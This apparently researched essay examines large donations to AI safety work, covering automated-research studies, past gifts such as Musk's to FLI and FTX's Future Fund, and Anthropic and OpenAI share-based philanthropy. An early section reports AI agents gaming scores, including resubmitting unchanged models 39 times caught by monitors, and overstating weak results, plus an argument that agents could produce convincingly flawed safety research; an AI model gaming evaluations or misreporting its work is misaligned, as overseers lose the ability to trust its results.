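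Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing and improving it, while the agents saw their scores and could try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. A fairer test would give the researchers the same chips and 48 hours of feedback.

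More surprisingly, the agents in 30 runs that began with one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that a senior researcher's initial suggestion may add little on problems with good tests.

The agents were cheaper than the researchers, but by less than the difference in hourly rates. A researcher cost $150 an hour, almost 40 times as much as an agent at about $4. But five agents worked on each fault for 48 hours, a total of 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 per fault and about $6,700 for all seven. The 28 researchers would have cost at most $33,600, only five times as much. The agents' total excludes the cost of the chips and of building and checking the tests.

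### Where the agents failed

The same model did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

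The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' judgment was the problem. They started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after small, weak experiments and then presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When their own automated reviewers criticised the research, the agents mostly added caveats.

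Neither agent used even half of its $3,000. A larger budget would have made no difference to them.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had spent months on their own answers. Still, a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test several.

The two studies suggest that money can already buy a lot of research where someone has built tests that researchers trust. Chen and colleagues found that gains from improving a model on only one test didn't carry over to others, so each fault needs several tests. Designing these tests takes judgment, so it is a good use of senior researchers' scarce time. A donor could pay for tests of faults that nobody can yet measure, and agents could then search for ways to fix those faults.

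For problems without such tests, agents may just shift the shortage to people who can check their work. The ten-fault study produced 1,601 methods, which would take one researcher 20 weeks of full-time work to read at half an hour each. The study used automated scores and monitors instead, which caught cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

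Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues describe a worse outcome in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). On tasks where people can't easily recognise a wrong answer, agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe that an unsafe new model was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Irving now leads Resolution, which has Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, so his argument doesn't come from a general doubt that money can help.

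Automated research can produce results within days, so its limits should show up quickly where good tests exist. Agents' scores on the tests they are trying to do well on will keep rising after their scores on hidden tests have stopped. Where good tests don't exist, a research group needs to look for failures deliberately, for example by planting known errors in a sample of the agents' papers and counting how many its reviewers find. If the reviewers miss four out of ten, the group should assume that similar errors are getting through in the other papers, and should hire people who can check the work before paying for more agents.

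## What earlier large donations did

Since 2015, several donors have tried to speed up AI safety work with one very large gift or a sudden large programme. The amount they announced was often quite different from the amount spent on the work.

| Year | Donor and recipient | Announced sum | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10M | At most $8M in two public grant rounds |
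| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30M | $10M a year for three years, with a board seat |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin to the Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency of uncertain value | Roughly $500M when sold |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund to many recipients | $100M to $1B planned | Around $100M in grants, some never paid |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160M | $108M firm, $52M conditional |

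### Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, relied entirely on volunteers in 2015. That January it held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*.

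This was a lot of money for a tiny field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations working on the subject, at about $1 million each. The first round of Musk's programme would pay out as much each year as the two spent together.

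FLI could spend up to $6 million of Musk's money on the first round, and had to pay it out evenly over three years. Because FLI was choosing all the projects at once, a one-year project costing $200,000 would use that much of the first year's $2 million but leave $200,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped to solve this by adding $1,186,000 of its own, which could pay for shorter projects. Its staff also suggested that some applicants spread their work over three years, and many agreed.

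That contribution gives a rare measure of how short of money the field was. Open Philanthropy's reviewers found more good proposals than $6 million could pay for, but 20% more was enough to fund all those the selection panel considered strongest. Any money well beyond that would have had to go to weaker proposals or be held until there were new researchers. So the round needed more funding, which is compatible with 80,000 Hours' argument from the same year that people were scarcer than money.

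The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a total of $6.5 million, so some of the planned money was probably never paid out. The grants varied greatly in size. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, while AI Impacts, a small project that studies when and how AI might transform society, got $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this would pay for about a year of a part-time researcher's work.

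In a second round three years later, FLI awarded ten grants totaling $2 million of Musk's money, as Conn (2018) reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops halfway through the first round of grants. Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives a similar number of papers. The workshop count includes events that grantees only attended or spoke at, so it overstates what the grants created. A donor can't tell from either number whether the research was useful for safety.

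Some grantees became prominent. Paul Christiano, who had a grant to study how AI systems could learn what people value, was a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy by March 2017. Owain Evans, who had a grant to work on the same problem, expanded an AI safety internship programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and led work on two papers in 2016. But the *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists him as a fellow of the "Alexander Tamas Initiative", which suggests that someone else was also paying for his work and that Musk should not get all the credit for it.

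Open Philanthropy tried to work out which projects would have happened anyway. It thought four of the 37 were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without the round. It was less sure about six policy projects and eight projects by people in effective altruism, many of whom might have done similar work regardless. If all 14 would have gone ahead anyway, the round added at most 23 projects. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these judgments because it hadn't studied the projects in depth.

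The round may also have affected government funding. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the grantees, argued for similar language in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. A few words in a large agency's call could direct more money to safety research than Musk's entire gift. But the official who contacted Russell did so partly because of FLI's open letter, and Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grants also influenced the official's decision.

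FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it required universities to keep overheads to 15% of each grant. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the application was so much work for so little money. Some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why few projects studied deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Two years later, Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to get grants.

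The round also took a lot of grantmakers' time. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, believed the results justified the money but was less sure they justified the hours he had spent.

### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) contributed less than a fifth of the money planned for the 2015 round, but it soon became the field's main funder. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside estimate that the organization gave about $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of its total giving. The estimate is probably too low or leaves out part of 2024, because Coefficient Giving itself reports committing $168 million that year.

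80,000 Hours says this growth turned a shortage of money into a shortage of people. But it was already reporting a shortage of researchers in 2015, before most of the growth, so Open Philanthropy may have made the imbalance worse without starting it.

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in AI safety went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week, a large commitment for the head of a foundation.

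OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead, because it wanted influence over one of the few organisations that might build "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought that safety researchers would need to work inside such organisations, and that a leading developer could make safety work more respectable and offer researchers better careers. It considered OpenAI fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but a seat on a company's board does not guarantee influence over what the company does.

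It is hard to establish what the seat achieved because board discussions are private. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether its partnership had led to any concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, a question outsiders can't answer. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined that year. She and other board members dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Open Philanthropy's original grant doesn't seem to have given it any lasting right to a seat.

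OpenAI would probably have existed and grown without Open Philanthropy's money. It had been operating since 2015 and had wealthy backers who had pledged $1 billion. If Open Philanthropy had refused, OpenAI could have asked those backers for more or turned to investors sooner than it did. Its research might also have been slower for a year or two, since the pledged money might not have been available yet.

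Hoffman (2017), an early critic, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's funding, OpenAI must have wanted something besides money in return for the board seat. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. People deciding where to give or work would later see that the best-known funder of AI safety supported OpenAI and that other safety organisations, many of them also funded by Open Philanthropy, weren't objecting. They would take this for a consensus.

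A commenter replied that OpenAI had little need for an endorsement because it already had famous founders and all the staff it wanted. There was also no evidence that the grant made anyone trust OpenAI more. The reply is a fair objection to Hoffman's account of OpenAI's motives, but his main worry was how people would read the grant a year later.

The 3% figure compares the grant with pledges. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that the $160 million for Resolution is about four times what Musk gave OpenAI when it was founded, which implies that Musk gave roughly $40 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was three quarters of that, so it may have mattered quite a lot to OpenAI's actual budget. Hoffman also argued that if the money did help OpenAI grow, a safety funder had paid to expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the risk.

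By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

Personal ties made Open Philanthropy's decision to fund OpenAI harder to trust. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Readers can allow for the disclosed ties, but they can't know what a funder without them would have decided.

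### Vitalik Buterin and the Future of Life Institute, 2021

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI coins of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began more or less as a joke. Its unknown creator had sent him half of all the coins in 2020. In May 2021, when their price had soared, he gave large amounts of them away.

The price on the day of a gift like this is a poor predictor of what the recipient will get. According to Fortune (2021), Buterin gave a tenth of all available Shiba Inu coins to a COVID-19 relief fund in India, and the price fell by 33%, leaving all the coins together worth $7.6 billion. The fund's tenth would have fallen from about $1.1 billion to $760 million on paper. Selling the coins could push the price down further, because a seller with a tenth of the supply needs many buyers.

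Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million from its share of the shiba inu tokens, but it got roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). Both figures come from Buterin's recollection five years later, so audited accounts would be a better source for the exact sum. The $1 billion in the headline is twice the amount in the article.

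*Future of Life Institute* describes a $25 million grant programme that FLI announced in July 2021. It focused on existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, and included support for PhD students. But $25 million is 5% of what Buterin says FLI received. He says FLI later turned to political advocacy. FLI now has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companion apps.

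Other AI safety organisations probably lost nothing because of this gift. Buterin had received the coins without asking for them, and if he hadn't given them to FLI, he might have kept them or given them to a different cause. Without the gift, FLI would have had to keep raising money from other donors, as it did after 2015, and could hardly have built a staff of this size so quickly.

Buterin apparently set no conditions that would have kept the money in research. This mattered because the gift was much larger than he had planned. If FLI had received $25 million, it might have run a research programme for a few years and then asked him for more, and he could have refused if he disliked its direction. Instead it received $500 million, enough to spend $25 million a year for 20 years without asking anyone for more.

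Whether the change of direction was a mistake depends on what the field lacked. Few donors can legally fund advocacy without limits, so someone who thinks political will is the bottleneck may consider advocacy the best use of the money. A donor who had meant to pay for research would reasonably be disappointed.

### The FTX Future Fund, 2022

The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was only one of its causes. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By November, when FTX collapsed, the fund had made grants worth around $100 million.

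Two of the largest known grants went to organisations that support other people's work. Fortune (2022) reports $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the effective altruism movement, and $15 million for the donor adviser Longview. Together they make up about a quarter of the total. Some of that money may have reached AI safety later, but nobody can tell how much from the size of the grants.

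Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who advised it, were also advisers to Longview. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that Beckstead took part in decisions about Open Philanthropy's contribution while he was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals to FLI. Such ties are common because few people in a small field know the work well enough to judge it, and most of them know the applicants. As a result, a second funder's approval may come from the same people as the first's.

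The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. In *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (2022), Beckstead and his colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that many they had promised would probably never be paid. They also had basic questions about whether the business that supplied the money was legitimate. A jury convicted FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later.

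A promised grant can do harm if it fails to arrive, because the recipient has already made plans. Suppose an organisation with a two-year grant of $1 million has received $500,000, spent $300,000 and hired four people. If the donor fails, the organisation loses the second $500,000. It may also need to hold back the remaining $200,000 in case someone demands the first payment back. If it does, it can no longer pay the four people, even though it still has money in the bank.

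Grantees had good reason to worry about repayment. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's estate reclaim some payments from the previous two years, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Future Fund was nine months old, so every grant it had made fell within that period. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to return an amount equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

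Other funders could replace only part of the money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from those who had lost Future Fund grants, but it also paused most new commitments in its work on catastrophic risks while it reconsidered its plans. So organisations that had never applied to FTX also found it harder to raise money. Money was still short in the 2024 grant round that Zvi Mowshowitz worked on.

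Without the Future Fund, some of its grantees would have found other donors in 2022, and others would have grown more slowly or never started. Slower growth might have been better for some of them, because an organisation that hires four people in spring and dismisses them in winter has used up its managers' time and may find it harder to recruit again. But the research grantees had finished by November 2022 kept its value, and so did any skills people had learned.

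### Coefficient Giving and Resolution, 2026

Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, a research nonprofit founded in June 2026 as Sequent, is 16 times Musk's gift to FLI. The money is for alignment research that uses mathematical theory and rigorous experiments to give people well-founded confidence in a system. Resolution plans to automate part of this work. Of the total, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution can pass on a small part of the firm money to outside researchers.

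Approval of the $160 million took six weeks from the first conversation. In 2015, FLI took more than five months after Musk's announcement to produce a list of 37 projects, which together were worth about a twenty-fifth as much. Giving away $160 million would take 50 grants of the average size that Coefficient Giving made for AI in 2026.

Resolution may therefore have cost other applicants little money. Coefficient Giving was short of time to make grants, and some of the $160 million might have gone unspent for another year. Other organisations may lose more from the people Resolution hires. If each researcher costs $1 million a year including computing (an invented figure), $108 million would pay for 36 researchers for three years, or about 6% of the technical researchers in Stephen McAleese's 2025 count. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, so it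 may draw people from groups that are already short of supervisors. AI safety gains more if Resolution recruits mainly from AI companies' product teams or from mathematics departments.

Nobody can judge the results yet. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, argues that AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory, and that a well-funded team can now use them to work much faster. If so, some useful theorems or experiments should appear within a year or two. A failure could also be informative, because if Resolution can't solve alignment, it aims to publish evidence of why the problem is hard. But a group can always describe disappointing results as evidence that a problem is hard, so it would help to know in advance what Irving and his colleagues would count as such evidence.

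### Hiring, prestige and choice of topics

All five donors changed who could get paid for which work, but in different ways. FLI's first round mostly paid for small projects at existing universities and institutes. Buterin's gift helped build one organisation with a permanent staff, and the grant to Resolution is meant to build another. The difference matters if supervisors are scarce, because a professor with a $180,000 grant can supervise a student within an existing group, while a new organisation has to find its own senior people first.

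Large donations probably affected the field's prestige most in 2015. Open Philanthropy called FLI's grant round that year the field's first formal call for proposals, and the winners included the current president and a past president of the main AI research association. Academics who had thought AI safety was eccentric could see respected colleagues accepting money to work on it. Open Philanthropy hoped its partnership with OpenAI would have a similar effect. Hoffman feared that it would instead lend the safety field's prestige to a company that hadn't earned it. After FTX collapsed, grantees who had welcomed a link to a famous donor in spring found it embarrassing, and by winter they were answering questions about it.

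Donors also influenced research topics without meaning to. FLI wanted a broad range of work, and the proposals covered subjects from autonomous weapons to the economic effects of AI. But its small grants and strict overhead limit suited people with cheap projects better than teams studying deep learning. A few years later, the size of Buterin's gift to FLI made a different kind of work possible. Resolution's focus on theory is deliberate, but it will also affect people outside the organisation if students begin to think that the jobs are in theory.

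### Dependence on one donor

The FTX case is the clearest example of the harm that depending on one donor can do, because so many organisations lost the same donor in the same week. An organisation can protect itself by having several donors, but that helps less if they react to the same event. Open Philanthropy paused new commitments in November 2022, so an organisation that had split its budget between FTX and Open Philanthropy could have had trouble with both.

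Years earlier, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained its grant to OpenAI, it wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget. It counted OpenAI's ample funding from other sources as an advantage, and admitted that the other organisations it had funded in the field were less well funded by others. In 2026 it is Resolution's only funder. Irving and his colleagues hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they have results to show, but until then Resolution could close if Coefficient Giving withdrew its support. Resolution is an extreme case, but the whole field relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, which provides more than half of the money that Manifund lists for it.

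Funding can also shrink in less dramatic ways than FTX's collapse. A fall in the value of a few technology shares could reduce several large budgets at once. A donor can change priorities or withdraw support from a person. In October 2026, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth, three days after announcing it, because it objected to his public statements. Other grantees will have noticed, and people who rely on one donor may become careful about what they say. Outsiders may then mistake their silence for agreement, which was Hoffman's worry about OpenAI in 2017.

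A donor can end up without influence over a grantee that doesn't depend on its money. OpenAI could manage without Open Philanthropy's money, so Karnofsky had to rely on persuasion. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft, after which $10 million a year was a very small part of its budget. FLI no longer needed Buterin once it had sold his coins. A grantee that can easily replace its donor is safer from a sudden loss of funding and freer to criticise, but also freer to do something the donor never intended.

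### Why five cases can't show the size of an effect

Comparing the field before and after a large donation doesn't show how much the donation added, because the field might have grown without it. Suppose researchers published 20 AI safety papers in the year before a gift and 80 a year some time later. If they would have published 30 a year without the gift, it added 50. If they would have published 70 because interest was growing, it added only 10. Observers would see the same publication counts in both cases, and they have no similar field without the donation to compare against.

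Interest in AI safety was growing in 2015. Musk said he gave the money because so many leading AI researchers had signed FLI's letter. The field's growing respectability was therefore partly a cause of his gift, so we can't treat all of that respectability as a result of the gift. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty working out what led to a government research programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions. It thought the publicity around FLI's grants might have contributed, but had no specific evidence for a connection.

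The selection of cases is also a problem, because people remember these donations for being huge, involving famous donors or ending in scandal. A $5 million gift that paid for an ordinary research group for several years is much less likely to have attracted a critic or a published review, although it might be a better guide to what most donors can expect. The five gifts also went to universities, a company and nonprofits, at times when the field had anywhere from a few dozen researchers to more than a thousand, so even a result common to all of them would be hard to attribute to their size.

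The money Open Philanthropy added in 2015 provides the closest thing to a measure of marginal value. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off before its grant. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. That is encouraging for projects that nearly missed out and received an average of about $150,000 each. But FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting the other grants, and Open Philanthropy gave no comparable success rate for the 29 projects above the cut-off.

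FLI could still learn more from that round if it has kept the reviewers' scores. It could compare the later careers of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one, much as Kyle Myers did with biologists. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in the share who stayed in AI safety would be about 30 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect. Adding the narrow winners and losers from FLI's later rounds would make the estimate more precise.

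## Planning a large donation

Much of the money that may reach AI safety in the next few years is held as shares in two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Headline figures of hundreds of billions of dollars combine shares that people have promised to give away with shares that their owners can already sell. Approved grants are a tiny fraction of either amount. A recipient who wants to hire someone next month needs to know whether a donor is offering pledged shares, shares that can be sold now, or an approved grant.

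### The money expected from AI companies

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The value of three pools of charitable money depends on the share price.

The largest pledge is from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their shares. They own about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, so the pledge was worth about $118 billion on 23 November. A month earlier, Sataua (2026) used the last private share price to value it in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. According to Anthropic's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable. The founders haven't decided who will get the money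 or when.

The second pool is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares worth about $74 billion. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and hasn't said when it will start giving. The third pool comes from employees, about half of whom take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. At the 23 November price, the pledged and matching shares were worth roughly $70 billion.

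Together the three pools cover about three billion shares. Every $1 change in the share price therefore changes their total value by about $3 billion, more than the 13 funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Most of these shares can't be sold yet. Lock-up agreements restrict sales by most employees for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and by the founders for up to a year, although some of the founders' shares may be released earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An employee with $4 million in shares might be able to give $400,000 now, and would have to wait until spring to give more.

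The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owned about a quarter of OpenAI in spring 2026, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's valuation of about $850 billion. By late September, the foundation had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million, according to Manifund. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements, whether or not the money has been paid.

| Money | Amount | Status in autumn 2026 | When recipients could get it |
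|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118B | Revocable promise | Some from about May 2027, most later |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Shares in a fund Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | $70B | Mostly locked up | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $220B | Owned by the foundation | When the foundation decides |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants | Over $750M | Approved | Nearly $200M already paid |

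Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies' listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give $37 billion. If AI safety got 12%, its estimated share of Coefficient Giving's grants from 2017 to 2024, it would receive about $4.4 billion a year, more than twice what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. At 2%, it would receive $740 million a year.

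Some early gifts have gone to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, and Semana's *Rockefeller y OpenAI anuncian una alianza de US$50 millones* (2026) describes a programme for city services. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that his organisation had "basically no idea" how large it would become, because the potential donors are a collection of individuals.

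### Now or later

Coefficient Giving argues for giving now because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. If the new donors arrive, they will also find more organisations able to use their gifts. Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient Giving with her husband, regrets an earlier delay on lead poisoning. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalls that her team identified it as a possible focus in 2019 and then waited for more data while children continued to be harmed.

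A donor who waits can learn from other people's grants. By late 2027 it should be clearer whether Resolution's mathematical approach works and how many of the 2026 fellows found jobs. Money may also become scarce again, as in Chuzeville's scenario for 2035.

Investment returns can make up for some of what is lost by delaying a donation. If a dollar next year achieves 80% as much as a dollar now, savings have to grow by 25% in a year to break even, but if it achieves 95% as much, about 5% is enough. So whether to wait depends mainly on how soon the donor expects the important decisions about AI to be made, and how much better the donor expects to choose where to give next year.

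Shares in an AI company are a poor place to keep money meant for later donations to AI safety. Anthropic's share price fell by 21% between its first trade and the close of its third day of trading. A serious accident with one of its models could lower the price much further, at the time when safety work most needed the money. A donor who can sell could move the money into safer investments or give it to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor later recommends grants. The gift to the fund is final, but these funds have no yearly payout requirement, so the donor should write down a date by which the money will be spent.

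For most donors, it makes sense to give now as much as a trusted recipient can use well within two years. They can set a fixed date to decide what to do with the rest.

### One recipient or many

A large gift to one organisation can pay for something that scattered grants can't, such as a new institute or a big computing budget. It also takes less time to investigate than many small ones, which matters when grantmakers are busy. Tuna accepts that many grants will fail, since a single great success can justify a whole set of them, but a donor with only one recipient has only one chance at that success.

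An organisation that spends $5 million a year might receive $15 million from a new donor, spread evenly over three years. The donor would then supply half the budget, and the organisation would have to shrink by half when the gift ended. If the donor split the same money evenly between three organisations of that size, each would grow to about $6.7 million a year and later shrink by a quarter.

Checking three organisations takes more work than checking one, and splitting the gift among them reduces risk only if they could fail for different reasons. Three groups that rely on the same research idea, or whose other donors all own Anthropic shares, may get into trouble at the same time.

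### A lump sum or instalments

The donor to the $5 million organisation can also change the timing of the donation. The table shows the organisation's total budget in millions of dollars, assuming its other income stays at $5 million.

| How the donor pays $15M | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Largest yearly drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
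| 7, 5, 3 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Paying $7 million, $5 million and $3 million over three years, instead of $5 million each year, reduces the largest drop in funding from $5 million to $3 million, but the organisation has to grow faster at the start. At a hypothetical cost of $250,000 per person, it would go from 20 staff to 48 in the first year instead of 40. If 15% of staff leave each year anyway, the organisation would have to dismiss about ten people over three years, with more warning, instead of about 14 when the gift ends.

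Hiring 28 people in a year may be impossible if nobody can supervise them. The five-year plan avoids this problem because its budget never rises or falls by more than $2 million. But it provides only $10 million in the first three years, so it suits a donor who expects the work to matter for a long time.

A lump sum protects the recipient if the donor loses interest or fails, as FTX did. The recipient can spread the spending over several years and sign a lease or a three-year job contract with confidence. However, the donor can no longer stop the funding if the work goes badly. The donor and recipient can share that risk if the donor pays for the first two years at once and they agree in advance on the conditions for paying for the third. A condition such as "publish the planned tests and hire a research manager" is easier to check than "make good progress", which invites argument and can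 make the recipient anxious to please.

Instalments should be fixed in dollars. If the donor had promised Anthropic shares worth $5 million at the opening price, those shares would have been worth $3.9 million three trading sessions later.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The risk of a sudden stop is much greater when a whole field has been growing. Between 1998 and 2003 the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from about $13.7 billion to $27 billion, or nearly 15% a year. After that the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), found that the fast growth and the slowdown created substantial adjustment problems for researchers. The extra money also did not fix long-standing problems that put young people off scientific careers.

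The success rate of applications for NIH research project grants fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006, although the budget was no smaller in nominal dollars.

This is partly because grants last several years. For example, a funder might spend $100 million a year on four-year grants, with $25 million becoming free for new ones each year. If its budget grows by 15% a year for five years, to $201 million, and then stays there, it can start new grants costing $66 million a year in the last year of growth. The next year it can only start grants costing $42 million a year, because earlier grants use up the rest. New grants fall by 36% even though the budget hasn't been cut, just as research groups that expanded are applying for money to keep their staff.

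AI safety funding has grown much faster than the NIH budget did. If Coefficient Giving's commitments merely level off after 2026, some organisations that hired that year will struggle to renew their grants. Machine-learning researchers can find other work more easily than most biologists, so they may suffer less, but the field could lose them to AI companies.

The NIH case supports planning for the end of a period of growth before the growth begins, though it doesn't show that a smaller increase would have produced more or better research. Freeman and Van Reenen also recommended favouring younger researchers, who have more years in which to use what they learn. In AI safety, funders have to weigh that advice against the shortage of supervisors.

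### When other donors leave

The instalment plans assumed that other donors would keep giving, but they may stop because an organisation that has just received $15 million looks as if it no longer needs help. The organisation may also stop asking for donations. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne, in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), studied more than 8,000 US charities and estimated that government grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising.

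If the $5 million organisation loses $2 million a year from other donors, the $15 million gift, paid evenly over three years, brings its annual budget to $8 million for those years, after which it falls to $3 million. The gift adds only $9 million to the organisation's spending and leaves it smaller than before unless those donors return. The field may lose less, since they may have given the $2 million a year to a needier group.

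A donor can ask the recipient's three largest supporters about their plans before announcing anything. The donor can also make part of the gift depend on other donations, as Jaan Tallinn did when he offered $10 million to the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that others put in another $10 million. This only works if the donor is prepared to withhold the money when others don't give enough, which may leave good projects unfunded.

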